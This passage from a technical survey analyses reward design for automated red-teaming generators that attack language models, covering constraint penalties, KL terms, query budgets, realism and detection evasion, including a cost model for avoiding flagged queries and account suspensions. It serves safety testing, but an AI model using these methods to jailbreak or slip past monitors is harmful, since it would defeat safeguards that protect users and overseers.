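| DiveR-CT, average score at least 0.9 | 0.869 | 0.728 | 0.110 |
| CRT, harm weight 0.4 | 0.692 | 0.559 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, average score at least 0.7 | 0.686 | 0.964 | 0.123 |
| CRT, harm weight 0.3 | 0.444 | 0.767 | 0.083 |
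| DiveR-CT, average score at least 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.969 | 0.128 |

At similar success rates, DiveR-CT's prompts are more varied than CRT's in every comparison. DiveR-CT also uses a different novelty reward, which could explain the result by itself. An ablation helps to separate the effect of the constraints from that of the reward. With a minimum average score of 0.7 and a novelty reward that, like CRT's, compares each prompt with the whole history, DiveR-CT succeeded 69.2% of the time. CRT had the same success rate with a harm weight of 0.4. DiveR-CT's two variety scores were 0.896 and 0.117, against 0.559 and 0.084 for CRT. Most of the improvement seems to come from the constraints, but the evidence is fairly weak. Each method was run only three times, and the constrained version did slightly worse on another measure of wording.

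Fixed weights are also hard to choose. A harm weight of 0.4 gave CRT a 69% success rate, but only 48% after a change to the novelty reward. At its default weight, CRT's success rate fell sharply against Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty weights need tuning and may depend on the model and task, and suggest adjusting them automatically. A minimum score is easier to choose because it is in the units the tester cares about.

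The same table shows a drawback of averaging in DiveR-CT. If every reply had scored at least 0.7, every prompt would have counted as a success. Only 68.6% did, and replies with scores near 1 offset the failures in the average. Some of these failures must come from early training, since the count covers the whole run. Testers can easily fix this for harm by discarding the failed prompts. Zhao and colleagues do so before using the prompts to make the target safer, but they describe no such filter for gibberish.

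In the published samples, some of CRT's prompts run words together into long hyphenated chains, despite the gibberish penalty. DiveR-CT's prompts mostly read as sentences, though many are nonsense that real users would be unlikely to type.

### Ending an attempt when a constraint fails

Auto-RT checks the constraints before anything else. If a prompt breaks one, the attempt ends there and the generator receives a penalty. Only prompts that pass go on to have their harm scored, and passing earns nothing by itself:

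$$\text{reward}=\begin{cases}J(g,x,y) & \text{if every constraint holds},\\ -C & \text{otherwise}.\end{cases}$$

The full penalty is a sum over the broken constraints, and $J$ can be the combined score from the target and its weakened copy.

In the shop example, gibberish would now score $-C$ instead of $0.9-\lambda$. Because it gets no credit for working, natural messages score higher for any positive $C$, and the tester doesn't need to know that the critical value was 0.7. The best generator succeeds 20% of the time, which is the correct solution to the per-prompt problem.

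The size of $C$ matters more when the generator can't fully control whether a prompt passes. Auto-RT's generator writes only a strategy, and a second model applies it to each request. Suppose one strategy breaks a constraint half the time and always succeeds otherwise, while another always passes and succeeds 20% of the time. Their average rewards are $0.5-0.5C$ and 0.2, so training favours the unreliable strategy when $C$ is below 0.6. Liu and colleagues rely on an earlier theoretical result that a heavy enough penalty gives the same best policy as the original constrained problem.

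The main reason given for early termination is that a weighted sum trains the generator poorly when attacks nearly always fail. The harm score is then almost always zero, so only the other terms vary, and the generator learns to satisfy those instead of learning to attack. With early termination, a prompt earns no extra reward for being more faithful or unusual than the limits require. However, a generator whose early prompts mostly break a constraint learns little about harm until it learns to stay within the limits.

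Liu and colleagues tested early termination and the weakened copy separately on 16 open models. The success rate is the average for each method's 100 best strategies, on requests outside the training set. The similarity score compares strategies with one another, so lower is more varied. These are averages over the 16 models:

| Version | Success rate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.8% | 0.57 |
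| With early termination | 24.7% | 0.52 |
| With the weakened copy | 29.2% | 0.61 |
| Auto-RT, with both | 38.4% | 0.52 |

Early termination adds about 3 points by itself and 9 points with the weakened copy. It also makes the strategies more varied in both cases, whereas the weakened copy alone makes them more alike. Variety was one of the two constraints, so this is fairly direct evidence that early termination enforces them as intended.

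The size of its advantage over a fixed weight is less clear. The main text says that the baseline trained on the constrained objective, but an appendix describes its reward as toxicity plus a KL penalty. If the appendix is right, the baseline may never have had the other constraints. The experiment also picks the 100 best strategies by their success on the same requests used for the reported results. This inflates every method's results, probably most for the more varied methods.

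A second test is even harder to interpret. After a defence against the first round of strategies, the early-termination version succeeded 38.3% of the time on average, compared with 16.0% for the baseline. But the early-termination version's success rate had risen from 24.7% before the defence, and on Llama 2 7B it rose from 0.6% to 14.4%. A defence should make attacks less successful, so these figures are weak evidence about variety.

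Multiplying scores is a softer alternative. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) has a judge rate each reply from 0 to 10 on how well it matches the goal ($a$), how harmful it is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$). The attack reward is

$$\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}.$$

A harmful, detailed reply about the wrong subject has $a=0$ and scores 0, whereas an equally weighted average would give it 0.67. Multiplication prevents other ratings from offsetting a total failure on one requirement, but still allows trade-offs between partial failures. For example, a reply that half matches the goal and is fully harmful and detailed scores 0.5, as does one that fully matches the goal and is half as harmful and detailed. The same judge also rates the prompt for faithfulness to the goal, coherence and fluency, and how well it follows its assigned strategy.

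### What is optimal under a KL penalty?

Most of these generators also pay a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. Hong and colleagues describe it as a common way to keep prompts close to natural language. For one goal, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\sum_x\pi(x)\,r(x)-\beta\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)},$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The logarithms here are natural ones, which only changes the scale of $\beta$.

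If the generator could be any distribution at all, we could solve this exactly. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the steps. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a multiplier $\nu$ for that condition and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(x)$ to zero:

$$r(x)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}+1\right)+\nu=0.$$

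Solving for $\pi(x)$ gives

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each prompt starts with its reference probability and gets a boost that grows exponentially with its reward. If two prompts have the same reward, their relative frequency stays the same as in the reference model.

Take three prompts, of which the reference model strongly prefers the one that never works:

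| Prompt | Reward | Reference | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90% | 74% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 9% | 20% | 6% |
| 3 | 1 | 1% | 6% | 94% |

With the stronger penalty, the best generator writes the useless prompt three-quarters of the time, and its average reward is 0.16. With the weaker penalty, it nearly always writes the prompt that works, and its average reward is 0.97.

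A hard limit leads to the same formula. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (2026) caps the divergence at a fixed value to keep the language coherent, and the cap determines $\beta$. In the example, a cap of about 0.12 corresponds to $\beta=0.5$ and a cap of about 4.2 to $\beta=0.1$. Even this hard limit applies to an average, because the KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the prompts the generator writes.

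A KL penalty also softens the all-or-nothing choice in the shop example. Suppose the reference model writes gibberish 1% of the time and $\beta=0.1$. A fixed gibberish penalty of 0.3 gives 36% gibberish, a penalty of 0.46 gives 10%, and a penalty of 0.6 gives 3%. So a fixed weight can meet the limit, but the right weight depends on $\beta$ and on how often each kind of message works, which the tester doesn't know before training.

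A real generator can't match $\pi^*$ exactly. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the objective falls short of its maximum by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. If $\pi^*$ has four equally likely prompts and the generator produces only one of them, the shortfall is only 0.14 at $\beta=0.1$, so the objective only weakly rewards finding the other three.

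### Why the penalty is a poor measure of naturalness

In this formula, a high reward can offset a prompt's low probability under the reference model. Raising the reward by 1 multiplies a prompt's weight by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. Zhao and colleagues list a KL weight of 0.001, which makes the factor $e^{1000}$. For comparison, a string of 50 tokens, the longest prompt their generator could write, has a probability of about $e^{-541}$ if each token is chosen uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. A reference model might give many such strings even lower probabilities, but a penalty this weak probably can't rule out gibberish, which makes their separate gibberish classifier important.

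The penalty also depends on length. A fluent 50-token prompt with a perplexity of 20 has a reference probability of about $10^{-65}$. Three tokens of gibberish, each with a one-in-a-million probability, have a reference probability of $10^{-18}$. If the two prompts work equally well, the optimum strongly favours the gibberish, whereas a perplexity limit would favour the fluent prompt because perplexity averages over tokens.

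A reference model measures how likely it is to generate a prompt, not whether a person could have written it, so an ordinary complaint about an unusual product might score badly while dull, repetitive text might score well. The penalty also doesn't check whether the prompt keeps the goal.

### Does the penalty hinder discovery?

Yin and colleagues argue that the KL penalty, which PISmith drops, gets in the way of finding attacks. They begin by splitting the divergence in two:

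$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-H(\pi)+H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\sum_x\pi(x)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(x).$$

The first part is the generator's negative entropy, so penalising the divergence rewards variety, which helps the generator find rare attacks. The second part, the cross-entropy, is large when the generator writes prompts that the reference model finds unlikely. Penalising it pulls the generator back towards an ordinary language model that has no information about the target's weaknesses.

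When developers train a chatbot to be helpful, they want this pull toward the reference model, because that model already behaves well and the penalty stops the chatbot from drifting into tricks that only raise its score. But an attack generator is useful only if it moves far from its starting point, so Yin and colleagues keep the entropy term and remove the cross-entropy term.

With only an entropy bonus, the optimum is proportional to $\exp(r(x)/\beta)$ and does not depend on the reference probabilities. In the three-prompt example at $\beta=0.5$, the prompt that always works then has a probability of 67% instead of 6%.

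But the example leaves out nearly all possible prompts. Suppose there are also a million gibberish prompts that never work. A pure entropy bonus gives each of them the same probability as any other useless prompt, and the working prompt's share falls below 0.001%. Under the KL penalty, the cross-entropy term makes the gibberish prompts' share negligible, provided the reference model almost never writes them.

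PISmith's cap on the entropy bonus has part of the same effect, but it doesn't directly favour readable text. A generator could have low entropy and still write the same gibberish every time.

Other researchers keep the KL penalty for this reason. *Active Attacks* describes it as a way to keep prompts natural and comprehensible and stop them collapsing into "adversarial artifacts". *RedRFT* includes it to keep the attack model from collapsing.

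*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) starts from the same split as PISmith but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It studies generators that try to fool a model which checks reasoning. If the reference model gives every option some probability, so does the formula for $\pi^*$, and the paper concludes that the generator can't collapse onto a few outputs. The mathematics is right, but the guarantee is very weak. In the three-prompt example, the first prompt's probability is 0.4% at $\beta=0.1$ but about $2\times10^{-20}$ at $\beta=0.02$, which is so low that no one would ever see the prompt. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) seems closer to the truth. It argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty merely opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

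Experiments by Hong and colleagues support part of PISmith's argument. They varied the KL weight in a task where the generator adds a few words to a film review and the target continues the text. A higher weight made the prompts more varied but less successful, and no weight they tried matched their full method on both counts. This is the expected result if the entropy part of the KL penalty adds variety and the cross-entropy part reduces success. However, their full method keeps the KL penalty and adds a separate entropy bonus, so a designer can use both.

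PISmith's results don't show whether removing the penalty helped. Removing it and giving extra weight to rare successes together added only 4 percentage points to plain GRPO's success rate. The large gains came after adding the entropy bonus, and Yin and colleagues report no version with both the bonus and the penalty. Their judge is also given only the injected task and the target's reply, so an unreadable prompt that worked would count as a full success.

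Unusual text may be acceptable in prompt injection, since perhaps no person reads the document that carries the attack. Penalising it could then exclude attacks that would work in practice. The shop's tester, however, needs messages that a customer might plausibly type. Without the KL penalty, that tester would need some other check on every message, such as a perplexity filter that ends the attempt when a message fails.

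## Which requirements disappear from the training objective?

A requirement that becomes a penalty is weaker than a strict limit, but it still affects training. Several requirements of the formal attack problem do not appear in the training objective, even as penalties.

A designer can build a requirement into the form of the attack, so the generator cannot break it. For example, if a tester pastes every generated message into a shop's customer chat box, no message can rewrite the operator's instructions. The designer can also put the requirement into the reward, check it only after training, or leave it out.

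The table sorts seven methods this way. Five appeared in earlier sections. The other two are attempts to put requirements back. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, train a generator to write attacks that resemble real users' prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, search for attacks that are also short and hard to detect. (REPRO is a search method, not a learned generator.)

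| Requirement | DiveR-CT | Auto-RT | PISmith | IHO | GPT-Red | Jailbreak-Zero | REPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal kept | no goal stated | penalty | judge | judge | judge | judge | built in |
| Natural text | penalty | absent | absent | KL penalty only | format check, sometimes | training pairs | absent |
| Attacker's channel | built in | built in | built in | built in | built in, plus checks | built in | built in |
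| Query budget | absent | cap on sampling | test only | test only | cap per attack | test only | cap on search |
| Detection | absent | absent | if in target | if in target | absent | absent | separate objective |
| Length | built in | absent | absent | built in | limit, sometimes | absent | separate objective |
| Resemblance to real users | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | training pairs | absent |

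"Judge" means the requirement enters only through the score for the target's reply. "Test only" means the researchers fix a number of attempts during evaluation, but not in the objective. "Absent" means the published objective has no term for the requirement, though the software may still have a limit such as a maximum output length. OpenAI describes GPT-Red's training as a series of steps instead of a formula, so its column is based on those steps.

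Only the requirement on the attacker's channel survives in every column, probably because it is so easy to enforce. Yin and colleagues, for instance, include the step that inserts the attack into a document in their formula for the target's input. The budget and detection requirements disappear most often because a reward $r(g,x,y)$ depends on one goal, one prompt and one reply, while a budget or an alarm may depend on everything the attacker has sent so far.

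A generator can come to meet a requirement that its training objective omits. The main formula in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* has no term for natural text, and its generator, IHO, began with many prompts of very high perplexity. Those prompts often drew incoherent replies, which the judge scored low, and by the sixth cycle most of the incoherent replies had disappeared. Readability improved because it happened to correlate with attack success.

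### Generators with no stated goal

Auto-RT is the only generator in the table with a separate check that the prompt keeps its goal. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) has a softer version. During its warm-up stage, a classifier decides whether each prompt matches the goal, and the reward is

$$R_{\text{warm}}=R_{\text{consistency}}+R_{\text{diversity}},$$

where the consistency term is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Because the two terms add up, an off-topic prompt can still earn a reward for being unusual. The paper's reason for a mild warm-up is that strict constraints early in training tend to trap the generator in a local optimum and reduce variety.

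DiveR-CT's generator receives a general instruction to write test prompts, with no specific goal that the prompts must preserve. A classifier then decides whether the target model's reply is unsafe in any way. Zhao and colleagues describe the same structure in CRT and in the original reinforcement learning method of Perez and colleagues, whose reward consists of a safety score and a KL penalty.

This suits a tester who wants any failure, but it gives little control over which failures turn up. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* observes that most earlier work never lists the behaviours it tries to elicit, so a reader has to infer them from the evaluation. A generator rewarded by a general safety classifier might learn to elicit only profanity, even though the classifier also recognises criminal advice, and still have a high average success rate. Safety classifiers also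 have little training data on newer problems, such as leaking data through a web address, so a generator that depends on one may never get a reward for finding them.

The paper's remedy is to state each goal in the generator's input and report success separately for each. The reward is low for output from which no attack can be extracted, slightly higher for a properly formatted attack that fails, and high for one that succeeds. The trained generator also beat its untrained version on goals it had never seen, as measured by detectors not used in training. But the reward doesn't check whether the prompt itself preserves the stated goal, so a trick that satisfies the rubric still counts as a success.

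Hu and colleagues take an intermediate approach. Their generator receives a policy describing a whole category of harm and may attack any behaviour within it. They trained it on nine of the 14 categories used by Llama Guard and tested it on those nine and the other five. Success rates rose two- to fourfold on both groups. With more than about 3,000 training examples per category, results on the unseen categories got worse, apparently because the generator had overfitted to strategies that worked on the first nine.

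### Why the reward leaves out the query budget

In their problem statement, Zhao and colleagues give the attacker a fixed number, $N$, of queries to the target to find a varied set of prompts that get unsafe replies. But $N$ appears in neither the reward nor the constraints.

It would be hard to put it there. Suppose a tester charges the generator an amount $c$ for every query. In GRPO, each prompt in a group goes to the target once, so every reward falls by $c$ and so does the group's average:

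$$(r_i-c)-(\bar r-c)=r_i-\bar r.$$

A penalty on queries cancels out and doesn't change what the generator learns, because the number of queries depends on the group size and the number of training passes, which the designer chooses and the generator's weights can't affect. *Climbing the Hill* (2026), which trains prompt-injection attackers with a curriculum, still uses a simple reward of 1 for a successful prompt and 0 for a failed one, with PISmith's loss.

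A penalty on queries could work if the attacker chose how many to send. GPT-Red can do this, up to a limit, by trying drafts on the defending model before it submits a final attack. But OpenAI discards the drafts and computes the reward from the final attack, so the reward as described includes no penalty for extra drafts. In one comparison, GPT-Red tended to try more drafts than GPT-5.5, as one would expect without such a penalty. It also succeeded more often with the same number of drafts, so the extra queries don't explain all of its advantage.

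Training for success within $k$ attempts, discussed earlier, puts a budget into the objective. But that budget covers only the attempts made after training, and a single-target generator may make most of its queries during training.

In tests of *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), an evolutionary search method, tight limits on the attempts per goal made the stronger models look much more robust but had little effect on the weaker ones. For Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 70B, doubling the limit from 10 attempts to 20 added very little. Two models that look similar under a generous limit could therefore look very different under a realistic one.

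The number of queries an attack uses also depends on which models are counted. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues had an untrained model write 1,000 prompts for each of 200 harmful behaviours. They sampled five replies to each prompt from each of two open models, then sent only the 30 best prompts to the target. At least one of the 30 worked for 99.5% of the behaviours on GPT-4o and 96% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each behaviour, the attack used about 10,000 replies from models the attacker controlled, but sent only 30 prompts to the target, whose provider might have noticed the attack.

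### Detection counts only when it changes the reply

Some detectors block the reply. *All you need to break LLMs* tests one, PolyGuard, which reads both prompt and reply and replaces harmful output with a fixed refusal. Training therefore steers the generator away from prompts that PolyGuard catches. Adding PolyGuard lowered IHO's success rate on its training goals from 62% to 35% against a model with the circuit breakers defence, and from 87% to 55% against Qwen2.5-7B. No other attack in the comparison exceeded 13% against circuit breakers with PolyGuard. Any generator in the table could get the same training signal if its designers put a blocking filter inside the target.

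A detector that only raises an alarm leaves the reply unchanged, so the reward can't reflect it. Suppose the shop closes a customer's account after the first alarm, though the reply that triggered it still arrives. Message A gets the forbidden code 30% of the time and raises an alarm 50% of the time. Message B gets it 20% of the time and raises an alarm 1% of the time. If success and alarms are independent, the chance of getting the code before losing the account is

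$$\frac{s}{1-(1-s)(1-f)},$$

where $s$ is the chance of success and $f$ the chance of an alarm. This gives 46% for A and 96% for B. Training on the judge's score favours A.

Attackers do get suspended in practice. The IHO experiments were first planned for OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended the researchers' account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research access grant for red-teaming. They avoided Anthropic's models for similar reasons and used GLM-5.3-Flash instead. The paper doesn't say what triggered the suspension, so we don't know which prompts, or how many, were too conspicuous. But IHO's objective doesn't penalise prompts that lead to a suspension, so a generator trained on it has no reason to avoid them. The suspension also affected the published results, which cover a commercial system whose provider let the experiment continue.

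The paper lists the number of trials among its criteria for a practical attack because a defender may flag an attacker who sends many queries, and it acknowledges in its scorecard that IHO needs significant numbers of samples in training. It suggests training on a stand-in model or finding prompts that succeed more often per query. Both reduce the number of messages the defender sees without making any individual message less suspicious.

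Counting flagged queries separately is a more direct approach. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) does this for attacks on image filters, where providers close accounts that submit too many forbidden pictures. The attacker's total cost is

$$N_{\text{unflagged}}+c^*N_{\text{flagged}},$$

with $c^*$ as the relative cost of a flagged query. Existing "stealthy" attacks try to minimise flagged queries alone, and one of them can send about a million ordinary queries for every 100 flagged ones. The paper estimates that the flagged queries would cost the attacker about 10 accounts and the ordinary ones about 400. Those figures put $c^*$ at 250, so an attack that ignores ordinary queries is badly wasteful too. The same sum could score a search for prompts, though its designers would need to know, or guess, how the provider decides to close accounts.

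### REPRO's four objectives

REPRO treats stealth and brevity as aims in their own right. Each prompt gets four scores:

- success, which counts a goal if the attack works in any of several deployment settings
- transfer, the average success over all those settings
- detectability, the number of words in the prompt that appear on a list of suspicious words
- length in tokens.

Alotaibi and Ahmed look for prompts on the Pareto front, where no other prompt is at least as good on all four scores and better on one. The front can include both a long prompt that usually works and a short one that sometimes works. Because they don't add the scores together, they don't have to choose weights in advance.

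The experiments don't test this idea. They use only one deployment setting, so transfer is the same as success, and Alotaibi and Ahmed say they report no measurements of detectability or length and no Pareto front. The search also stops as soon as the judge accepts a prompt, without looking for a shorter or less conspicuous one. Across 211 behaviours on five targets, more than half of the searches ended within the first 24 queries, the size of the starting population, so the four-way selection never ran in those cases.

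When the search for a single goal continues, every candidate has failed so far, so success and transfer are both zero. A bonus of at most 0.1 for near misses helps to separate the candidates, but selection otherwise favours those that are short and free of suspicious words. A very short, useless prompt can therefore stay on the Pareto front.

The word count is also a crude stand-in for detection, because the target's actual filter might recognise an attack with none of the listed words or let through a harmless message with several. Length is easier to measure, but a limit on it needs a reason. IHO limits prompts to 32 tokens to save computing time, since longer prompts brought no consistent improvement and 64 tokens took 0.80 seconds to generate instead of 0.28.

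REPRO's results show how much a reported success rate can depend on the lack of a query budget. It succeeded on every behaviour it tried, across 36 targets, with a median of 24 queries per behaviour and a maximum of 5,589. If each target had cut the attacker off after 24 queries, the success rate on the 211 behaviours would have been more than half but less than 100%. Earlier attacks also help keep the median low, because up to eight of the first 24 prompts can come from attacks that succeeded on other behaviours. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge both points and warn against ranking REPRO against methods with fixed budgets.

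### Jailbreak-Zero's trade-offs

Hu and colleagues measured what happens when a generator also has to resemble real users. They define three quantities besides the success rate:

- **Coverage** is the share of harm categories in which more than 10% of the generator's prompts succeed. The definition allows 10,000 generated prompts per category and ignores near-duplicates of earlier successes.
- **Diversity** is the number of distinct topics in a sample of 1,000 successful prompts, averaged over categories.
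- **Fidelity** compares the generated prompts with real ones, using a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on user prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. For each category, it is the perplexity of the real prompts divided by the perplexity of the generated ones:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{real}}}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{generated}}}.$$

A fidelity of 0.5 means that the generated prompts have twice the perplexity of real ones. Unlike the perplexity filters described earlier, which only test whether a prompt looks like text, this measure tests whether it looks like something people type to a chatbot.

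Each prompt went to Llama 3.1 8B five times and counted as a success only if the judge found all five replies unsafe. A prompt that draws an unsafe reply 80% of the time would pass this test only about a third of the time.

Hu and colleagues trained the attacker, Gemma 3 27B, with DPO on pairs of successful and unsuccessful prompts, much as IHO does. To increase diversity, they started from a larger set of pairs and removed those whose successful prompts were most alike. To increase fidelity, they added pairs in which both prompts had succeeded but one looked more like a real user's. An unrealistic prompt can't be preferred in such a pair for being more harmful, so these pairs give a cleaner signal than a penalty subtracted from the judge's score.

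| Training | Categories covered, of 14 | Success rate | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Success only | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Success and diversity | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Success and fidelity | 12 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| All three | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

When the objective rewarded only success (second row), training more than doubled the success rate, but the prompts covered fewer topics and looked less like real ones than before training. Adding the fidelity pairs reversed the loss of realism but lowered the success rate by about five percentage points. With all three aims, the generator beat its untrained version on every measure. Its success rate was about eight points lower than with training on success alone, which seems a modest loss.

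Without training, realism was more expensive. Hu and colleagues tried mixing the attacker's next-token probabilities with those of the user model:

$$(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,p_{\text{user}}.$$

At $\alpha=0.2$, fidelity rose only from 0.475 to 0.498, while the success rate fell from 21.1% to 12.6%.

The experiments show better trade-offs than the starting point, but they can't establish that the results are "Pareto optimal", the term used in the title, because another method might do better on every measure. The fidelity figures also need some caution, because the same GPT-2 model selected the training pairs and calculated the score. The generator may have learned to produce text that GPT-2 scores highly as well as text that resembles what real users write, and the paper reports no test in which people judged whether the prompts looked real.

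### Does a worst-case test need realistic prompts?

Many researchers leave realism out on purpose. *All you need to break LLMs* describes the aim of robustness research as finding every harmful behaviour that an attack can elicit. On this view, a realism requirement only gets in the way. If $\mathcal{X}_{\text{real}}$ is the set of prompts a real user might write and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all prompts, then

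$$\max_{x\in\mathcal{X}_{\text{real}}}h_g(x)\le\max_{x\in\mathcal{X}}h_g(x).$$

A target that is safe against every prompt is also safe against realistic ones. Attackers do not have to write like ordinary users, since they can find a working string of gibberish online and paste it into the chat box.

Hu and colleagues reply that a company with a deployed product mainly needs to refuse harmful requests from actual users, not nonsensical prompts produced by an algorithm. In the earlier shop example, a filter that stops all gibberish cuts the worst case from 90% to 20%, but customers who type normally succeed as often as before, so a developer who looked only at the worst case would have fixed the wrong thing first.

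Some evidence suggests that machine-written attacks differ from human ones. Diao and colleagues found that human-written red-teaming prompts generally succeeded less than 10% of the time, well below automated ones, and suggest that the human prompts were too simple. This rate may understate what people can do, because the prompts came from existing collections, which developers may have trained their models to refuse. Nasr and colleagues argue that people who adapt to a particular defence do much better. Still, the finding suggests that a generator's success rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would succeed.

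Realism doesn't always make a test narrower. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) rewrites prompts from the point of view of either a red-teaming expert or an ordinary user, and finds that the ordinary-user personas can produce more varied prompts. But in Jailbreak-Zero, adding the fidelity pairs alone reduced the number of topics from 182 to 169. The effect probably depends on how the designer defines a realistic user. Most people whose prompts appear in a general chatbot dataset aren't trying to cause harm, so prompts that resemble theirs may not resemble those of someone who is.

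The inequality concerns the true maximum, but a generator finds only some of the prompts that work. If training rewards gibberish and natural prompts equally, the generator may produce only gibberish and never explore natural messages that also work. An unrestricted test can then miss the failures that users will meet. A developer worried about determined attackers should therefore run an unrestricted test, and one worried about ordinary customers should run a separate test with realistic prompts.

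Hu and colleagues also recommend fidelity for estimating how often a product with live traffic will break its policies. Their generator can't supply that estimate by itself. Even if every prompt looked real, training would have selected the ones that succeed, so the 48.4% success rate is a poor estimate of how often real users get unsafe replies. A tester needs a random sample of what users type to measure that.

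## Why do trained generators repeat themselves, and what restores coverage?

When Hu and colleagues trained their generator on success alone, its successful prompts covered fewer topics than before. The objective rewards this narrowing because, for a single goal, the generator's average expected harm $\mathbb{E}[h]$ is highest when it writes only the best prompt, or prompts tied with it. In the earlier shop example, three kinds of message succeed 90%, 60% and 55% of the time. A generator that writes each kind a third of the time succeeds 68% of the time. One that always writes the first kind succeeds 90% of the time, though the tester would rather know about all three.

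Training tends to pick a favourite even when two messages work equally well. Give every message its own adjustable weight $z_x$, so that its probability is proportional to $e^{z_x}$. The gradient of the average is then

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[h]}{\partial z_x}=\pi(x)\,\big(h(x)-\bar h\big),$$

where $\bar h$ is the generator's current average. Because of the factor $\pi(x)$, the more common of two equally good messages gets the bigger push. Suppose A and B always work, millions of other messages never do, and the generator starts by writing A 2% of the time and B 1%. If training follows this gradient exactly, B's share has fallen to about 0.2% by the time A's reaches 90%. Training has almost eliminated a message that never fails, because another one had a head start. (A real generator's prompts share weights, so the numbers would differ.)

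Researchers have tried several remedies, and they usually report that the resulting prompts are more varied. Variety is easier to measure than coverage. If $F$ is the set of prompts the generator has found and $S(\tau)$ is the set of all prompts that work often enough, then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|F\cap S(\tau)|}{|S(\tau)|}.$$

Variety compares the members of $F$ with each other, so anyone who has the prompts can compute it. Coverage also requires $S(\tau)$, which nobody can list, and a useful version would count kinds of prompt instead of individual wordings. Suppose the shop's bot fails on ten kinds of message. One generator finds two of them and phrases each in hundreds of dissimilar ways, while another finds six and words them all similarly. The first generator could easily score higher on a measure of wording variety, even though the second covers more kinds.

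### The first trained generator

Perez and colleagues encountered this repetition in 2022. They attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also generated the attacks, and a smaller version of it classified the chatbot's replies as offensive or not.

They began without any training, by prompting the generator to list questions one might ask someone. Of 500,000 different questions, 3.7% drew offensive replies, which gave 18,444 failures. They then fine-tuned a copy of the generator on those failures and trained it further with reinforcement learning, using the loss

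$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{A2C}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}}).$$

A2C is an older algorithm related to PPO that also learns its baseline, and $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the generator at the start of this stage. Perez and colleagues included the KL penalty to stop the generator from collapsing onto a single high-reward question. They tried values of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4 for $\alpha$.

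They describe the aim as maximising expected harm, but the reward they used was $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the judge's probability that the reply is offensive. Text without a question mark got −3 instead. The logarithmic reward rises steeply as $p$ approaches 1. A question whose replies score 0.99 half the time and 0 otherwise gets an average reward of 2.3, while one whose replies always score 0.8 gets only 1.6. The reward therefore also pushes the generator towards the few questions that draw the most extreme replies.

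With $\alpha=0.3$, the trained generator drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, over ten times the untrained rate. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, which often worked. With $\alpha=0.4$, it succeeded less often, but its questions were about as varied and as difficult for the chatbot as those written by paid human testers.

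Perez and colleagues assessed variety with Self-BLEU, which measures how much a question's word sequences overlap with those of other questions from the same source. They took 2,598 questions from each method, compared each question with 1,000 of the others, and recorded the closest match. The measure includes questions that got harmless replies, not only the prompts that worked. They acknowledge that their approach can't find every failure. Of the human-written questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% from the trained generators and 2.3% from the untrained one. This difference suggests how much a single source can miss. They concluded that people and machines were concentrating on different failures.

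### Paying for novelty

A KL penalty or an entropy bonus looks only at the generator's current distribution. If a generator has been choosing at random among the same four messages for a month, its entropy is still 2 bits, and neither term tells it that the tester has seen those messages before. Hong and colleagues therefore gave their generator, CRT, a reward that depends on its history:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[J(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}-\lambda_E\log\pi_\theta(x)+\sum_i\lambda_iB_i(x)\Big].$$

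The third term is the entropy bonus. The $B_i$ are novelty rewards, one for wording and one for meaning. The wording reward is the negative of a prompt's overlap with everything the generator has written so far. The meaning reward uses an embedding $e(x)$, a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. With $n$ past prompts in the memory $M$, and every embedding scaled to length 1, the average version that Zhao and colleagues describe is

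$$B_{\text{mean}}(x)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x'\in M}e(x)\cdot e(x').$$

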